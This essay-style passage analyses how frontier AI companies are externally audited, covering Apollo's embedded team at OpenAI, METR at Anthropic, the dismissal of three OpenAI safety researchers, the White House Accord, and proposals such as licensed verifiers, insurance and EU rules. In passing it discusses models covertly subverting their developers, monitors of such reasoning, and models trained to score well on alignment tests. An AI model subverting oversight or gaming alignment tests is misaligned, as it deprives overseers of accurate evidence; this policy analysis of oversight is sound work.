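The four claims in Apollo's pilot are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything just because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

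The rule on conversations is tighter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned by talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of permission a "meta-transparency" right and treats such rights as essential to the pilot. They let readers see that something is missing. Readers of METR's industry-wide report in May could not have told whether a company had left.

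The same rule gives OpenAI control over the testimony that would embarrass it most. An employee who said that managers had overruled a test result would probably be describing a meeting and have no data file to prove it. If OpenAI declined to confirm the account, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

Goodfire's task is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the task looks much like contract work, and under the ISO/IEC classification it would probably count as a first-party check. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is a good sign of its independence. But an evaluator's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it for billions.

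In September, Altman had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both Von Arx's criticism and OpenAI's reply.

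The critics are right that the published terms fall short of the pledge. An ordinary employee can read messages and talk to colleagues without asking the company's permission. METR has broad access at Anthropic, but at OpenAI its access is for now limited to one training run, within which it sets its own priorities. OpenAI said its programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of late September. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. He still welcomes the programme, because OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

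### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigators.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but that it gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job, and believes OpenAI really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns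 or worked closely with outside groups could be next. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces their statements.

OpenAI says the three researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers' open letter described, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, they also said OpenAI remained committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts. Five weeks later it signed the four agreements.

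Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. OpenAI has not said publicly what the breach was, and it has a legitimate reason to keep personnel matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers, but those people had no more evidence than anyone else. It also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. If so, both sides agree that contact with outsiders was part of the case but disagree about whether it was improper.

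The effect on colleagues may be much the same either way. An employee who does not know what they may share will say less to an evaluator, and the researchers wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it agreed with the recommendations in their letter, including one to keep open dialogue between in-house and outside researchers. A written rule on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would help both sides. The whistleblower protections in California's Senate Bill 53 cover disclosures to public authorities and to people with authority inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

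### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have promised the Trump administration that they will appoint outside auditors. Their executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in late September, which contained four commitments but no dates. In early December the administration's AI task force agreed on dates with the companies, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

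| By | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a safety monitoring team of its own, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

The pledges are voluntary, although Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The accord sets no date for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. The auditor is also due a month before the standards it might audit against, which are the company's own. For xAI, whose framework named no internal body to monitor risks, meeting even the first deadline would be a real change. For Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have safety teams and outside evaluators, the January board review is probably the most useful item.

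### Grading how deep an audit goes

AI audits can range from a two-day visit to a permanent presence at the company, so in *Frontier AI Auditing* Miles Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded their non-profit institute, AVERI, to promote outside auditing of AI companies. Level 1 covers audits of limited duration and resembles the best outside assessments that companies now accept. At higher levels, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's own claims. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors, and should be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced.

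The scale would let readers compare claims. A reader who saw a review labeled "level 1" would know that it relied partly on the company's good faith, as METR's first review of Anthropic did. A six-person team with employee-like access seems to go beyond that level, but it remains far from the top level because Anthropic still decides what the team cannot see.

A higher level would not by itself change who hires the auditor. The level measures how hard it would be to wrongly believe the company, and the company could still choose the friendliest auditor able to work at that level.

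### Licensed verifiers and the FRONTIER Act

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed another design, "regulatory markets", in which the government controls who may act as a checker. It would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk of some harm, and license private bodies to check for them. Developers would have to buy the service from one of these bodies. The government would supervise the bodies and withdraw the licence of any that did the job badly.

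Private bodies that check developers can pay specialists more than a government agency usually can, and can change their methods faster than a legislature can change a law. Some schemes are voluntary and reward developers for taking part. For example, Senate Bill 813, introduced in California in 2025, proposed giving developers that obtained certification a legal defence in lawsuits over harm.

Such a reward makes a pass more valuable, so a developer has more reason to shop for a lenient verifier. It also reduces the fear of lawsuits that would otherwise make the developer careful. Regulators could limit shopping by assigning verifiers at random, as the Gujarat trial did, or by requiring developers to disclose every verifier they approached. Without one of these rules, competing verifiers would face pressure to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before 2008.

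Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which is not law, would give more of the power to government. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the revised text as of early December. The bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could stop a release without a published rule for when it should. It would also have to argue each case on evidence that came largely from the developer. The FAA lacked the facts about the 737 MAX even though it had written standards, and this regulator would also lack binding standards. But the bill is one of the few designs that would let someone outside the company block a model before the public is exposed to it.

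### Insurance and an industry body

Mandatory insurance would bring in a checker that loses money when it is wrong. Suppose a law required a developer to carry $1 billion of cover, and an insurer put the chance of a full claim at 1% a year. The insurer would need at least $10 million a year in premiums to break even. If an audit persuaded it that the chance was 0.5%, the break-even premium would fall to $5 million, so the developer could save up to $5 million a year by allowing the audit. If the insurer also had to approve a model before release, it could block the release.

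Insurers have less incentive to check for the worst accidents. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the insurer would pay 1% and would have little reason to study the other 99%. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that courts should therefore award punitive damages in smaller accidents that came close to a catastrophe, so that the developer pays for the risk it ran. Insurers also need records of past losses to set a price, and few exist for frontier AI. Nuclear operators share the cost of damage above each plant's own cover. A similar arrangement would suit this problem better than separate policies, but AI developers would have to accept liability for one another.

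A standards body run by the companies could use the same idea of shared exposure. Its inspectors would come from the industry, as INPO's do, and would know what to look for. A joint standard would be an improvement on each company writing its own, and rivals would have some reason to object to a threshold that suits only the company proposing it. But all of them would gain from a low standard, and competition law may limit what they can agree about withholding products. King and Lenox's findings on Responsible Care are a reason to doubt that such a body would work without a regulator behind it.

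### Government testers and existing law

Government testers take no money from developers, and the British and American institutes already examine models before release. However, developers mostly grant this access voluntarily, and they decide what to do with the findings. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.5 before the British institute could verify its final safeguards.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large AI developers to describe in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to disclose with each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. It does not require them to use outside evaluators. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law.

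The European Union goes further, partly through its Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model that poses systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if they search early and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The developer initially decides whether either exception applies, and the second may be common while evaluators are scarce. Companies can also decline to sign, as Meta did, and show by other means that they comply with the AI Act.

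The Act itself gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a model, appoint independent experts to do so, demand changes, and restrict or withdraw the model from the European market. Developers do not need its approval before release, so these powers apply mainly once people are using the model.

| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who picks the checker | Who pays | Who publishes | Who can stop a release |
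|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic sets the thresholds, METR its own criteria | Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, after redactions | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI, with agreed claims | OpenAI | METR's donors for METR | The assessors, after redactions | OpenAI |
| White House Accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | Not specified | Each company |
| Licensed verifiers | Government in outline, verifiers in detail | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Depends on the licence | The state, if a pass is compulsory |
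| Mandatory insurance | The insurer, above a legal minimum | The developer | The developer | Usually nobody | The insurer, by refusing cover |
| Industry body | Member companies together | The body | Member companies | The body, if it chooses | The developer, under pressure from peers |
| Voluntary government tests | Testers choose tests, the developer its thresholds | Government | Taxpayers | Both, in part | The developer |
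| EU AI Act and Code | Law in outline, the developer in detail | The developer, and the Commission for its own checks | The developer, and the Commission for its own checks | Mostly private reports to the Commission | The Commission, mainly after release |

The arrangements tried so far have made the most progress on publication. They have not changed who picks the checker or who can stop a release. Only METR has solved the payment problem, by refusing the companies' money.

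### Auditors whom the client chooses

Critics of private auditing compare it with accountancy, where the audited company hires the firm, and some conclude that only state regulation is adequate. Anthropic has conceded part of the point by saying that pooled or public funding would be better. Developers could pay a levy into a fund controlled by a public body, which could also choose the evaluator, so that the evaluator's payment would not depend on its verdict. Developers would still have a legitimate say in security checks on evaluators, since an evaluator who leaked a model's weights could do great harm.

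METR's refusal of company money separates it more clearly from developers but is harder for other evaluators to copy. Donors decide how much checking happens, and many of them share METR's concerns, so topics they care less about will attract less money. Evaluators also need access from developers, which can influence them much as payment would. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Her firm would benefit from better terms for evaluators, but METR has said much the same about its own need for good relations with developers.

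### Too few evaluators

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic had compared its embedded evaluators with the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Krell replies that the banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. His employer sells security services, and more embedded auditors would mean more work for firms like it, but his arithmetic is sound. Apollo's team at OpenAI amounts to 24 person-months of work, spread over four broad claims. If each of the six companies in the accord had a team of six that could not work elsewhere, the industry would need 36 people with skills that the developers are also hiring for.

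A small team can do more than Krell acknowledges if it chooses its own samples. An auditor who picks 300 internal records at random and finds no breach can be about 95% confident that breaches affect fewer than 1% of records. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare events, however. If one record in a million described a serious incident, a sample of 300 would include one about 0.03% of the time. To find such events, evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look, so access to staff and internal messages matters more than the size of the team suggests.

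Developers could also help evaluators do more by adopting common formats for training records and monitoring logs. Apollo's staff have to learn one company's systems from scratch, and METR's staff have to learn two companies' systems. Common formats would reduce that work, though companies have little reason to adopt a rival's format unless someone requires it.

### Evaluators who share the companies' outlook

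METR, Apollo and the safety teams they assess read the same papers, use similar methods and often worry about the same things. Apollo had done several research projects with OpenAI before it began assessing the company. OpenAI's first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise focuses on models that covertly subvert their developers. Nobody in either programme is assigned to ask whether a customer could use the model for surveillance, or whether the list of risks is too short.

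When evaluators share an outlook, the danger is that they make the same errors, not that they are lenient. People who worry most about a loss of control may judge a company more harshly than its customers would. Anthropic's other choices of evaluator reduce the danger of shared errors a little. Accenture knows how businesses use AI, and Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, which has been affected by another developer's failure. Under the ISO/IEC scheme, a check by Hugging Face might count as second-party because the company has a user's interest in the result, and that kind of partiality would be a useful addition.

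### Nothing settled to audit against

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of losing control of AI, doubts that the field is ready for audits. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught their models to do well on those tests.

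Apollo's answer is to have the developer state specific claims and then try to refute them. One good counterexample would refute a claim such as "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use," and testing it is a manageable task for six people. But they can test only the claims that both sides agreed to test. If nobody had written down a claim about contractor platforms, for instance, an evaluator working this way could have spent four months at Anthropic without learning that the biological weapons filters on those platforms were off.

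Cotra wants companies to publish the underlying evidence, because she thinks nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that outsiders cannot inspect. Embedded evaluation only partly meets this demand. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI can redact the evidence behind a conclusion but leave the conclusion itself, and readers would then have to trust Apollo instead of OpenAI.
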